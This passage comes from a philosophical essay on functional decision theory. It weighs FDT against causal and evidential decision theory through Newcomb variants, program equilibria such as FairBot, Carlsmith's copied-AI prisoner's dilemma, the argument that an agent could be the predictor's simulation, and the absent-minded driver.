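The fourth step can fail if the agent uses CDT's formula to value the default, which is two-boxing. Suppose that the predictor is perfect and the agent is already certain that she will one-box. She is then certain that box B is full, so the formula values two-boxing at $1,001,000. One-boxing is worth only $1,000,000, so it doesn't beat the default, and she two-boxes. To avoid this, she has to value the default at what she would get if she were going to follow it, which is $1,000.

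Pragmatic FDT handles the calculator example because it doesn't depend on what the minus sign means. But it makes the recommended act depend on the agent's skill. If two agents with the same evidence face the same simulating predictor and only one notices the equivalence, then under pragmatic FDT that agent should one-box and the other should two-box. The proposer accepts this and says that agents with different abilities can legitimately decide differently.

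That is tolerable in a guide for agents with limited time and intelligence, and in every decision theory in this debate the right act already depends on the agent's beliefs. It is less satisfactory as an account of which act is right. We would normally say that the agent who missed the equivalence made a mistake, but pragmatic FDT gives no grounds for calling this a mistake.

The difficulty about sameness also arises in the third step, where the agent needs a probability that the equivalence holds. The proposer sets this probability at zero for a gene that matches people's choices 99.9% of the time, because nobody has seen a gene change with an agent's decision. That reason also applies to a finished prediction, which nobody has seen change with a decision either.

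A randomized trial can still distinguish a predictor that simulates people from one that reads their genes. Suppose experimenters persuade a random half of a group to one-box before the predictor examines anyone. The persuasion will change the simulator's forecasts but not the gene-reader's. A CDT agent can accept this result, though, because persuading people before the scan affects the forecast causally. The trial shows that the simulation tracks people's reasoning, but it doesn't settle whether an agent who has already been scanned can treat the forecast as hers to decide.

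### From an exact copy to a passport

Most predictors are not exact simulations, and FDT's recommendation depends on how the forecast came about.

An exact simulation is the easiest case. It computes the same function as Fiona's brain, so she one-boxes. But two runs of the same program must also have the same input to count as the same computation, and it isn't always clear when they do.

In *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) describes a problem similar to the one with two labelled copies, but with more agents. A thousand identical, deterministic agents, each with a different serial number, cannot communicate. Each may pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone who didn't gets $1,000,000, and volunteers get nothing. loops thinks the version of FDT that selects a single act will treat the thousand decisions as independent, because the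 agents observe different numbers, and nobody will volunteer. The version that selects a policy can have one numbered agent volunteer and the rest refrain. Before an agent learns her number, that policy is worth about $999,000 to her. FDT doesn't specify how to break the tie between the thousand such policies.

The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the simulated Fiona saw a calendar reading Monday, and the real Fiona's calendar reads Tuesday. If the date is part of the input, act-selecting FDT gives the two days separate nodes. Unless an arrow connects them, Fiona's choice on Tuesday doesn't affect Monday's forecast, and she two-boxes. Policy-selecting FDT also has her two-box, because the best policy is "one-box on Monday, two-box on Tuesday", which leaves her with $1,001,000. FDT recommends one-boxing only if the predictor shows the copy Tuesday's date or Fiona counts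 the two calendars as the same input. Pragmatic FDT gives a similar result for an agent who can detect whether she is in a simulation. She takes one box if she is and both if she isn't.

A simulation with noise calls for some arithmetic. As an illustration, suppose that a share r of the predictor's forecasts come from running Fiona's computation and the rest are independent of it. Let b be the chance that an independent forecast fills box B. Then

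- One-boxing: r × $1,000,000 + (1 − r) × b × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: (1 − r) × b × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The terms containing b cancel, so one-boxing is better when r × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000, that is, when r exceeds 0.1%. If the independent forecasts are coin tosses, the predictor is right with probability r + (1 − r)/2, which is 0.5005 at r = 0.1%. EDT also favours one-boxing above that accuracy. FDT and EDT therefore recommend the same choice for noisy simulators of this kind, whatever the value of r.

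A coarse psychological model is harder to classify. Suppose a predictor asks people a few questions about money and risk and is right 90% of the time. We might let r be the chance that her forecast would have changed if Fiona's function had given a different output. A friend who imagines herself in Fiona's position and thinks the problem through may well reproduce some of Fiona's reasoning, while a questionnaire that only sorts people into cautious and greedy may reproduce none of it.

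The predictor's model is a different program from Fiona's, so applying this definition of r means asking what one program would output if another gave an output that, mathematically, it doesn't give. In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, jessicata (2026) argues that such questions have no answers and that FDT is therefore ill-defined. For an exact copy, FDT's defenders can avoid part of this difficulty by stipulating that both runs change together. They have no comparable stipulation for programs that are merely similar.

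If the predictor looks only at a gene, FDT's graph has no arrow from Fiona's decision function to the prediction, just as it has none to the lesion in the smoking lesion problem. So r is zero, and Fiona takes both boxes. An EDT agent who doesn't know whether she has the gene takes one box, because doing so is evidence that her genes led the predictor to fill the opaque box.

The nationality predictor also has an r of zero. Pragmatic FDT extends MacAskill's example of the Scots and the English. A Scot who understands that the predictor expects every Scot to one-box should take both boxes, because the million will be there and she will get $1,001,000. If many Scots do this, the predictor will stop being accurate.

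| How the predictor forecasts | What FDT recommends |
|---|---|
| Exact simulation with the same input | One-boxing |
| Noisy simulation | One-boxing if r is above 0.1% |
| Coarse psychological model | One-boxing if the forecast depends enough on the agent's reasoning |
| Gene | Two-boxing |
| Nationality | Two-boxing |

### Does FDT two-box in most versions of the problem?

MacAskill argues that most ways of predicting a choice belong at the bottom of this table. A predictor might know how the agent behaved in the past, or might have painted a box in the agent's favourite colour to tempt her. Neither method involves running anything like the agent's algorithm. If he is right, FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of the problem that is supposed to motivate it.

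Part of this charge depends on what the agent knows. The usual story leaves out how the predictor works, so Fiona has to divide her confidence among several possible methods. The calculation with r applies here too, if r is her probability that the forecast came from her own computation. She should one-box if r is more than one in a thousand, which is the ratio of the two prizes. That threshold would rise to 10% if box B could hold only $10,000.

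Two-boxing can be easy to defend when the agent knows the predictor's method. A Scot who knows that the prediction depends only on her passport learns nothing about the box from her choice, so even EDT tells her to take both. A prediction based on a gene is a harder case for FDT because she doesn't know whether she has the gene. One-boxers nearly always end up rich in the gene case, just as they do when the predictor runs a simulation.

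The AI researcher Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT's defenders could accept two-boxing against predictors of this kind. MacAskill replied that the theory would then lose much of its motivation, since the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor used a simulation. This is a good objection to anyone who supports FDT because one-boxers get rich. It has less force against someone who supports FDT because a simulation of the agent already includes any reasoning that might change her mind. A gene doesn't reflect that reasoning, so an agent whose gene predicts two-boxing can still reason her way to taking one box and find it empty.

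### Does the recommendation switch abruptly?

If FDT treats simulations and mere correlations so differently, its recommendation has to change somewhere between them. MacAskill illustrates this in two ways. In one, a physical condition such as a lesion inclines people to one-box and also puts money in their boxes. FDT recommends two-boxing in this case. MacAskill then adds a person who looks for the condition and fills the box if she sees that it will lead somebody to one-box. He presumes that FDT's defenders will now recommend one-boxing, and he finds it arbitrary that adding a person should matter so much.

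They don't have to recommend it. If this person looks only for the lesion, she is like the predictor who looks only at eye colour, and Fiona takes both boxes with or without her. If she works out Fiona's decision by going through Fiona's reasoning, that reasoning makes the difference, and a machine that did the same would have the same effect.

In the other version, the condition grows more complicated in tiny steps until it is a full predictor. At some step FDT must switch from two-boxing to one-boxing, and MacAskill finds it very implausible that a tiny physical change could affect which choice is rational.

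The illustration with r answers part of this. As r rises, the advantage of one-boxing, r × $1,000,000 − $1,000, grows smoothly from −$1,000 and passes through zero at r = 0.1%. The recommended act changes suddenly there, but the two acts are worth the same at that point, so Fiona's choice matters little when r is close to 0.1%. Any theory that recommends different acts at the two ends of a smooth series has to switch somewhere, as EDT does when the predictor's accuracy passes 0.5005.

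This works only if r changes smoothly, and in MacAskill's series it may not. Fiona might know every physical detail of the process at each step, so r can't represent uncertainty about how it works. She still has to decide whether it computes her function. Suppose the process is 99% accurate at one step. One-boxing is better by $979,000 if she draws the arrow, and two-boxing is better by $1,000 if she doesn't. If the arrow must be either present or absent, a tiny change in the process can shift the comparison by $980,000.

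A defender could let the arrow come in degrees. She could consider many ways Fiona's reasoning might have gone and set r to the share of them in which the process would have followed it. The value of one-boxing would then change gradually along the series instead of jumping. But r would depend on which alternatives she includes and how much weight she gives each, and FDT has no rule for choosing these either.

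### Cooperation between programs

Computer scientists have studied how different programs can coordinate without anyone measuring how similar they are. Each player in a one-round prisoner's dilemma submits a program to play for her, and the programs can read each other's source code. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, neither can gain by switching, because it would defect against any other program. He called such an arrangement a program equilibrium. This equilibrium is fragile, since an extra space in one program's code would end the cooperation.

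Mihaly Barasz and colleagues removed the need for identical code in 2014. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Suppose two programmers write FairBot differently. If there were a proof that both programs cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so the proof's conclusion would be true. Löb's theorem, which also produced the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem, then guarantees that the proof exists, so both programs cooperate. Andrew Critch later extended the result to programs with limited resources.

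FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although it could safely defect. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. In *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search*, transhumanist_atom_understander calls the results disappointing, partly because the best performer, PrudentBot, has such an odd form. The writer also dislikes the rule that a program defects whenever it finds no proof, because in practice somebody has to choose how long it should search before giving up.

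These programs can cooperate safely because each reads the other's code before it acts. Fiona rarely has the predictor's code, so she would have to estimate what the programs can prove. A player doesn't need FDT to benefit from these programs. If a CDT agent has to submit a program and expects to face FairBot, she has good reason to submit FairBot rather than a program that always defects, because submitting FairBot causes her opponent to cooperate.

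## Is it one choice, or two choices that match?

Suppose that the predictor's machine runs exactly the computation that the agent's brain will run, on exactly the same input. Two-boxers can agree that the two results will be the same. Defenders of a single choice infer something stronger:

1. The brain and the simulation run the same computation on the same input, so their outputs must match.
2. What her brain outputs is up to her.
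3. If one thing is up to her and another must match it, the other is up to her too.
4. So what the simulation outputs is up to her.

Most of the disagreement is about step 3, which extends her control from an event in her own head to one that finished yesterday.

### Control over the distant past

Step 3 doesn't mention computations, so it applies to anything that must match what she does. In a deterministic world that includes a great deal, because the state of the universe at one time and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later.

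Drescher accepted this consequence in his 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. He defined a property P that a state of the universe has if, under the laws of physics, it leads to his right hand being up a billion years later. If he wants the universe of a billion years ago to have had P, he only has to raise his hand. He cannot change that past state and does not cause it, but he claimed to have exactly as much choice about whether it had P as about whether to raise his hand.

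The philosopher Peter van Inwagen used a closely related principle to argue that determinism rules out free will. *The Consequence Argument* describes the core of his reasoning as a transfer of powerlessness:

1. I have no control over the state of the world before I was born.
2. I have no control over the laws of nature.
3. If determinism is true, that state and those laws together entail everything I do.
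4. If I have no control over some facts, I have no control over what they entail.
5. So if determinism is true, I have no control over what I do.

The fourth premise also applies to the boxes. If the agent had no control over yesterday's simulation, and its result guaranteed what she does today, she would have no control over what she does today. So if she does control today's act, she must control yesterday's result as well, which is what step 3 was meant to establish. (Strictly, the guarantee also depends on both machines working properly, but that isn't up to her either.)

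Anyone who accepts van Inwagen's principle must therefore conclude either that nobody in a deterministic world has a free choice, as he did, or that people there have a choice about some facts concerning the past, as Drescher did. A two-boxer who thinks that deterministic agents make real choices has to reject the principle. Lewis's account of counterfactuals gives her a way to do so. On his account, if she had acted differently, a small miracle would have occurred just before her act, and yesterday's simulation would have been the same. She could therefore have acted differently without having a choice about the simulation. This gives her a reason to reject step 3 that is independent of Newcomb's problem.

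Drescher's conclusion is less extravagant than it sounds, because raising his hand doesn't let him choose how warm the oceans were. The states with property P may have nothing in common except what they lead to. This control is useful only if someone offers a prize that depends on P. Drescher pointed out that Newcomb's predictor does something very similar when she examines a snapshot of the agent and pays out if it leads to one-boxing.

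### Limiting control to shared computations

Defenders of FDT don't have to claim that Fiona controls the ancient universe. No arrow in her graph runs from her function to the positions of particles a billion years ago, so those positions stay the same when she supposes that the function has a different output. The same positions then lead to a different result, because her function is one of the steps between them and the result.

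In *Can you control the past* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a program that is copied on Monday and makes a choice on Friday. The choice doesn't alter Monday's state or the rules by which it develops, but in choosing, the program decides what Monday's state will always have led to. Anyone who runs an untouched copy of that state forward will see the same choice. Carlsmith thinks we can change the past here about as much as we can change the future in a deterministic world. In his view, we can't strictly change either, but we can for practical purposes.

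This makes the claim more modest, but it also weakens the argument for it. The agent's act is tied to the earlier state of the universe as strictly as it is to the simulation, so if a strict tie doesn't give her control over the earlier state, it doesn't give her control over the simulation either. FDT's defenders have to add that she decides the output of a function, wherever it runs. But then step 2 becomes ambiguous. "What her brain outputs is up to her" could refer to what happens in her brain today, which a two-boxer accepts is up to her, or to the function's output, which a two-boxer doesn't accept is up to her. The four steps persuade only someone who already accepts the second reading. To support that reading, its defenders rely on examples where separating the two outputs looks like a mistake.

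### The case for a single choice

Drescher began with the objection that a deterministic machine cannot choose. He imagined an agent in a simulated world with fruit on one side and a cliff on the other. The program already determines which way the agent will go, but the agent still works out what would happen if it went each way, and it goes toward the fruit because of that calculation. For Drescher, choosing means carrying out this kind of process. The result is predetermined, but so is the sum of a list of numbers, and the addition still takes place. In *Good and Real*, he made the same point using the spinning of a motor.

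Drescher compared two-boxers to an agent who goes without a piece of fruit because she refuses to move, on the grounds that she can't change what is already settled. He thought two-boxers make a similar mistake when they say that acting for the sake of the million is pointless because it is already in the box or not. The comparison works against an argument that relies only on the contents being settled. But two-boxers usually add that walking toward the fruit causes the agent to get it, while one-boxing doesn't cause the million to be there, and the comparison doesn't address that difference.

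Carlsmith's main case is a prisoner's dilemma that is harder for a causal theorist to dismiss. A deterministic AI wants money only for itself. The authorities make a perfect copy of it, move the copy far away, and give both programs identical inputs: a room, a whiteboard and some markers. Each can send $1,000,000 to the other or take $1,000 for itself. The two programs are too far apart for even light to carry news of one choice to the other in time.

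The copy does whatever the AI does, so the AI can make words appear on the distant whiteboard by writing them on its own. If it were offered ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, it would fail however it reasoned, because its copy would reason the same way. So either both send the million and each ends up with $1,000,000, or both keep the thousand and each ends up with $1,000. Carlsmith thinks it would be crazy to keep the thousand.

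He also objects to the numbers that CDT uses. Suppose the AI is 99% sure that its copy will keep the thousand. CDT then values the options as follows:

- Sending the million: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000
- Keeping the thousand: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

But an AI that sends the million will receive a million, and the AI knows this. A causal theorist can reply that these figures are meant to rank acts, not to forecast payoffs. If the AI becomes certain that it will keep the thousand, CDT correctly values keeping it at $1,000 but values sending the million at $0. The second figure is still wrong as a forecast, but the AI never sends the million and so never tests it.

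Nobody in Carlsmith's case rewards a type of character, whereas the predictor in Newcomb's problem might seem to reward people for being irrational. His argument also doesn't depend on an earlier commitment, since the AI can reason through it equally well before or after the copying.

One of Carlsmith's readers objected that he treats the two matching outcomes as available and the two mismatched ones as impossible, even though only one matching outcome is consistent with the program that the authorities copied. If both twins keep the thousand, "if you had sent the million, your twin would have too" supposes something impossible, and Carlsmith doesn't solve the problem of evaluating such counterpossibles. But before deciding, the AI can rule out both mismatched outcomes and can't yet rule out either matching one. That is a good reason to leave the mismatched outcomes out of its deliberations,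 even without a theory of counterpossibles.

The philosopher John Leslie called the relation between exact doubles quasi-causation, and argued that someone who kills a bird with a stone ensures that her double kills one too. Practice runs can strengthen the sense of control. The narrator in Leslie (1991) has already faced the two boxes twenty thousand times, often deciding as randomly as possible at the last moment, and the predictor has been right every time. Carlsmith describes similar trials with play money, in which the player reaches for one box and then lunges for both. He admits that the sense of control is strongest when the match holds however the player decides. A predictor who reads genes would soon fail such a test, but a faithful simulator would pass it. Still, a two-boxer can watch all twenty thousand runs and maintain that taking both boxes was worth $1,000 more each time,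 and Carlsmith says he has no deep answer to that.

### The case for two choices

The brain and the simulation run at different times, in different places and usually in different materials. If someone had unplugged the predictor's machine halfway through, the agent would still have chosen. Yesterday's forecast would also have been made even if she had died this morning. If both of Carlsmith's twins keep the thousand, each performs only its own act, so each has taken $1,000 and neither has taken $2,000.

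A common cause explains why the acts match. The authorities copied one program, or the predictor scanned one brain, and everything that happened afterwards in both places followed from that. Two prints from one negative also look alike, but neither controls the other. A defender of the single choice can answer that someone could spoil the prints' match by retouching one, whereas the twin can't spoil its match because anything it might try is part of what the authorities copied. But this shows only how much the common cause determines, not that there is a further connection the twin could use.

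Control between exact copies would also have to run in both directions. If the AI moves its copy's arm by moving its own, the copy moves the AI's arm in the same way. Carlsmith first calls the copy a puppet, then says the AI is equally the copy's puppet, and finally that neither is a puppet. Another reader compared the twins to two atoms in separate rooms that start with the same position and velocity. The atoms will always do the same thing, but neither makes the other do it, and it would be odd to say that either chooses.

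According to one reply, this confuses two levels of description. A chess program's move follows from the laws of physics, but it would be silly to ask why the program then bothers to analyse positions. At the level of programs, one can say that the algorithm selects the move wherever it runs. Vladimir Nesov, who devised the counterfactual mugging, took this view of the twins, preferring to think of the agent as the algorithm, whose instances carry out what it decides, rather than as one instance that controls the others.

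Nesov's proposal avoids control in both directions and keeps the common cause by changing what the word "agent" refers to. A two-boxer who thinks of herself as a particular human being need not accept this change. She can say that she is one of an algorithm's many instances and is deciding what that instance will do.

Both sides can therefore agree on the number of events and their causes, and still disagree about what the agent should hold fixed. The common cause explains why mismatched outcomes never happen, so it would be strange to cite it as a reason to include them in the calculation. Carlsmith's case seems to me to count heavily against holding the copy's act fixed. But it doesn't establish that the twins make one choice, because EDT also recommends sending the million, and an EDT agent can regard the copy's act as a separate event and her own act as excellent evidence about it. Carlsmith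 concludes that CDT is wrong and is unsure what should replace it.

### What an agent may treat as open

Causal theorists have their own account of what is up to an agent while she deliberates. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, takes the states in CDT's formula to be dependency hypotheses, which are complete descriptions of how the things she cares about might depend on what she does. Two of these matter in the twin case: "my copy sends the million whatever I do" and "my copy keeps the thousand whatever I do". "My copy does whatever I do" is not included, because she knows that she has no causal influence on the copy. So her own act is up to her, but the copy's act is not, even though she doesn't know what it is.

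Calling even her own act open may seem odd when a nearly infallible predictor has already forecast it. The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey came to think that Newcomb problems are not decisions at all. He argued that someone with so much evidence about how her acts correlate with the world cannot see her deliberate choices as causing anything, and so cannot see herself as choosing freely. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, replied that an agent's beliefs about what she is about to do are closely tied to the immediate causes of her doing it. He argued that by making up her mind, she can create evidence that outweighs any earlier correlation, so while she deliberates she is free to believe what she likes about her own act.

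A one-boxer will notice that, if the simulator is faithful, this new evidence is as good about the box as it is about the act. Joyce can answer that an agent's making up her mind helps to cause the act but has no effect on the box. This is a clear rule for what counts as open, but a one-boxer would dispute it.

The rule is hardest to apply when the agent is sure that her act is predetermined. Solomon points out in *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem* that the agent must then consider inconsistent combinations, such as sending the million in a world whose past guarantees that she keeps the thousand. Such a combination has no sensible utility, yet its probability is above zero in the reasoning behind two-boxing.

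Joyce later suggested, in a discussion of Ahmed's bets, that an agent whose act is already determined isn't really facing a choice. If she thinks a deterministic law probably holds, she should evaluate her options only on the assumption that it doesn't. Kment objects with another bet, offered to someone who is nearly certain of determinism:

| | Determinism is true | Determinism is false |
|---|---|---|
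| She bets on determinism | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She bets against it | −$1,000,000 | $1 |

If she follows Joyce's suggestion, she considers only the right-hand column, so she risks a million dollars to win one dollar, and she will almost certainly lose. Carlsmith's AI would be even worse off, because it knows that it is a deterministic program and so has no column to consider.

Kment's own rule avoids this result by having an agent assume that each option is compatible with everything she cannot causally affect. But it makes her choice depend more on determinism than on the simulation. Suppose she thinks a full box and an empty one are equally likely, and the predictor is 99% accurate. If she is certain that the past determines her act, she uses EDT's figures and takes one box. If she is certain only that the past made one of the acts 99.99% likely, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing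 $501,000. A tiny amount of randomness in her brain would therefore make her two-box, although the simulation would be almost as faithful as before. Kment defends this sudden change by arguing that the probabilities relevant to each option change just as suddenly.

### How far would a single choice extend?

If an agent decides for every run of her reasoning, she may be deciding for other people as well as for simulations of her. Carlsmith imagines reading about prison camps in the First World War and hoping that the guards were kind. He wonders whether this gives him a weak reason to be kinder himself, since his kindness might be slight evidence of theirs. Under FDT, he would have such a reason only if the guards' conduct came from reasoning that he shares.

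Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a case, Procreation, in which the reasoning is shared and the result is unwelcome. An agent is deciding whether to have a child. She is sure that having one would make her miserable, but she also has reason to believe that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended remaining childless, there is a significant probability that she would never have existed, and she would much prefer a miserable existence to none. So FDT recommends that she have the child.

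Suppose existing is worth 100 to her and the misery would reduce that by 10. Let r be the probability that her father's decision would have been the same as hers. Having the child is worth 90 and staying childless is worth (1 − r) × 100, so FDT recommends having the child whenever r is above 10%. A CDT agent in her position stays childless and keeps the full 100.

One of Schwarz's readers replied that nobody could be in this position. The agent's father had a child only because his own father had reasoned in the same way, and so on back through the generations. The first of these ancestors had no such father, so he had no reason to make himself miserable by having a child, and the family would have ended with him. Schwarz answered that he didn't mean the case to be deterministic. The father only probably followed FDT, and people who follow FDT sometimes act against its advice. This shows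 that the agent could exist. Schwarz added that he couldn't see even a statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here.

FDT's defenders can also say that father and daughter face different inputs, since she knows things about her family that he didn't and they live in different decades. If those facts are part of the input, a single policy can have the father procreate and the daughter refrain, so FDT wouldn't require her to procreate. But the same reasoning gives different inputs to Tuesday's agent and a simulation that saw Monday's calendar, so defenders need a reason to count the daughter's extra knowledge and ignore the date.

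They could instead accept the result. Nesov pointed out that an algorithm's choices often determine which of its instances exist. He imagined rooms numbered 1 to 5 on the outside. Each copy of the algorithm writes an integer on the blackboard in its room, and a room is occupied only if its number is within one of that integer. If the algorithm writes 2, rooms 1, 2 and 3 are occupied, and if it writes 7, every room is empty. On this view, the daughter is choosing whether people who reason as she does will come to exist, and she gives up her own happiness so that they will. But this is easier to accept from the algorithm's point of view than from hers, because she already exists and staying childless will not undo her father's decision.

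### The duplicate who has already defected

In 2026, the critic who raised the gene objection to FDT described another puzzle about how far one choice extends. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a duplicate who was psychologically identical to her at every moment before the game. The duplicate has defected, which seems to give the agent reason to defect too, since cooperating would only cost her money. But if she defects, she and the duplicate have behaved alike, which suggests that they run the same algorithm, and in that case she should cooperate. If she cooperates, they have behaved differently, so they apparently run different algorithms, and she should defect.

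If the agent has learned that her duplicate defected, the two had different inputs. Carlsmith considers a version of his own case where a light tells one twin that the other has already chosen. The other twin had no light, and some people start to reason differently when they see it, so it is no longer obvious that the choices will match. FDT's recommendation then depends on how much the duplicate's choice without the light still reflects what the agent's function outputs when she sees the light. If it doesn't reflect that at all, she should defect.

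The critic anticipated this reply and stipulated that the agent's decision isn't based on the duplicate's. The question is then what she has most reason to do given all the facts, including ones she doesn't know. The answer depends on why the duplicate defected:

- If both are deterministic and have the same input, she will defect too. FDT still ranks cooperating higher, because it has her suppose a different output for both players at once. Two faithful followers of FDT would have cooperated, so these two are following some other procedure.
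- If a cosmic ray or some other accident made the duplicate defect, that act did not come from the shared function. FDT then recommends defecting, because cooperating would get her nothing.

Neither version is circular. The critic's puzzle is circular because it lets the agent's own act settle whether the two run the same algorithm, whereas FDT requires her to settle that before she compares her options. But the puzzle does expose a gap. If people are not deterministic, two of them could be identical until the game begins and then reason their way to different answers without any accident. Their identical pasts would not show whether they were running one computation when they chose, so FDT would need some other fact to decide it.

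## Could you be the simulation, and is that reason enough to take one box?

Someone who counts the brain and the simulation as making two separate choices may still have a reason to take one box. If the simulation is good enough, a deliberating agent cannot tell whether she is the person in front of the real boxes or the copy in the predictor's machine. If she is the copy, the predictor has not filled box B yet and will fill it only if she takes one box, so her choice would have an ordinary causal effect on what the box contains.

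The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published the idea that you could be the simulation on his blog, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005). The statistician Radford Neal, who discusses it in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), had reached it independently about twenty years earlier, in a paper that the journal *Mind* rejected. Both argue that any memory might affect what a person does, so a predictor who is almost never wrong would have to know practically everything about her. Aaronson's example, in *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, is someone who decides by counting the letters in her first-grade teacher's name. Both conclude that the predictor would need a simulation so accurate that it amounts to a second copy of the agent. Lewis had discussed prediction by replica in 1979, and Neal, in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), finds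 it strange that Lewis showed no sign of noticing that the agent might be the replica.

### One chance in a thousand

Suppose the agent wants the real person to have the money, whether she is that person or the simulation. The table shows what the real person receives.

| | She is real, and the copy one-boxed | She is real, and the copy two-boxed | She is the copy, and the real person will one-box | She is the copy, and the real person will two-box |
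|---|---|---|---|---|
| She one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| She two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing is $1,000 better in the first two columns, and one-boxing is $1,000,000 better in the last two. Neither dominates, so a CDT agent has to consider how likely she is to be the copy. If s is that probability, she should one-box when

s × $1,000,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000

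which is when s is above 1/1001, or just under 0.1%. If there is one person and one copy, and nothing she knows bears on which she is, s is 1/2. One-boxing is then better by $499,500.

Neal adds that a well-informed friend no longer clearly favours taking both boxes. If the agent is the copy, her friend may not be there, and a friend who is there and understands the situation will advise her to take one box.

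Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, point out that the agent in this argument influences either the physical choice or the prediction, but never both. Under FDT she settles both at once. With an exact simulation, FDT values one-boxing at $999,000 more than two-boxing, twice the $499,500 difference in the simulation argument. If somebody convinces the agent that she is the real person, she takes both boxes under CDT but still takes one under FDT. A causal theorist can accept the simulation argument and still believe that a choice cannot affect a prediction that has already been made.

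### Could she know that she is conscious and the copy is not?

Neal relies on functionalism, the view that a system has a mind if its parts play the right roles, whatever they are made of. On this view, a detailed simulation of a person is conscious. The critic of FDT who raised the gene objection in 2026 replied that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious. The agent knows she is conscious, so she would then know she isn't the simulation.

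One answer to the critic is that any difference the agent can act on would make the prediction wrong. Suppose she decides to take both boxes if she finds that she is conscious, and one box otherwise. If an unconscious copy correctly registers that it has no experiences, it takes one box, she takes two, and the predictor is wrong. If the copy instead goes through the same steps as she does, it concludes "I am conscious" and takes both boxes, so the prediction is correct and she finds box B empty.

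This shows that her knowledge would not make her rich, but it doesn't save the causal argument for taking one box. If her experience proves to her that she isn't the copy, s is zero and CDT recommends two boxes, even though the copy reached the same verdict. Neal accepts this. He would treat an unconscious simulation like a forecast based on statistics about similar people, and he takes both boxes when the prediction is made that way. A functionalist will answer that the agent's conviction doesn't prove she is right, since the copy reaches it by the same steps and is mistaken. FDT's recommendation doesn't depend on who is right, because an unconscious simulation can compute the agent's function as well as a conscious one.

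One could also restate the argument without mentioning consciousness. It needs only that the agent's evidence leaves open whether she is the real person or the simulation. This condition is still demanding, since she could find out from a clock that runs differently in the simulation. The condition also fails when the predictor doesn't simulate anyone. Aaronson once wrote a simple program that guessed which of two keys a person would press next, and it was right 70% to 80% of the time for most people. Nobody who played against it had reason to think she was inside it, so the argument gives no reason to one-box against a predictor of that kind.

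Neal doubts that anyone could simulate a human being perfectly, partly because quantum physics rules out copying an unknown physical state exactly. A program on a digital computer would be easy to copy, but he leaves open whether two identical runs of such a program would be two conscious beings or one. If they were one, it would be unclear what the program meant by asking "Which run am I?"

### Does the copy have a stake in the money?

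The simulation will probably end soon after it makes its choice, and it will never spend anything. If the agent is the simulation and cares only about money she herself will hold, her choice makes no difference to her. She should therefore decide as though she were real, and CDT again recommends taking two boxes. The critic made this objection too, noting that decision theorists usually assume a self-interested agent.

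Neal's original argument allowed for this by supposing that the copy sympathises with the real person, or that the agent had always meant to give the money to charity. The second supposition is enough by itself, because a charity benefits equally whichever of the two she is. Even slight sympathy will do. If the agent, supposing she is the copy, values a dollar for the real person at c times what a dollar of her own would be worth to her if she were real, she should one-box when

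s × c × $1,000,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000

With s at 1/2, c has to be above only 0.1%.

In 2026 Neal went further and doubted that complete indifference to the real person is coherent. He argued that who a person is changes from minute to minute, so somebody who cares only about "me" has no reason to care about her own future. This seems too strong, because a selfish person can care about whoever will remember her present thoughts, and the real person will not remember anything the copy thought.

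Selfishness leads to inconsistency over time. Suppose a man is about to be copied, and one of the two men will then choose between one scoop of ice cream for himself and two scoops for the other. Beforehand, he wants the chooser to give the two scoops away, since he could turn out to be either man. Once he knows he is the chooser, a selfish CDT agent keeps the single scoop. He might wish he had bound himself in advance, but that isn't a reason to give up the scoop now. The causal argument for one-boxing therefore applies only to agents with some concern for the person outside.

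### The absent-minded driver

In 1997, the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described a simpler case in which one person faces the same choice more than once without knowing which occasion it is. A driver has to take the second exit from a highway to get home. Taking the first exit is worth 0 to her, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The exits look alike, and when she reaches one, she can't remember whether she has already passed the other.

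She can't plan to do different things at the two exits, but she can plan to continue with some probability p at each. The plan is worth

4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

The expected payoff is greatest when p is 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always continuing is worth 1, and always exiting is worth 0.

Battigalli (1997) explains that Piccione and Rubinstein argued that the best advance plan may be one the driver no longer wants to follow on the road, although her preferences haven't changed. Suppose she can't randomize. Her best plan is to continue both times, which is worth 1. When she reaches an exit, it is equally likely to be either one, so leaving the highway now seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2. But if she acts on this reasoning, she leaves at the first exit and gets nothing.

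If she can randomize, a CDT agent has no reason to abandon the best plan. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), which also uses the driver, explains that such an agent assumes that departing from her plan at one exit wouldn't cause her to depart from it at the other. Let the plan be to continue with probability 2/3. She reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so 3/5 of her arrivals are at the first and 2/5 at the second. If she takes these shares as her probabilities, her options are worth

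- Exit now: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5
- Continue now: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

Neither is better, so she can let chance decide as planned.

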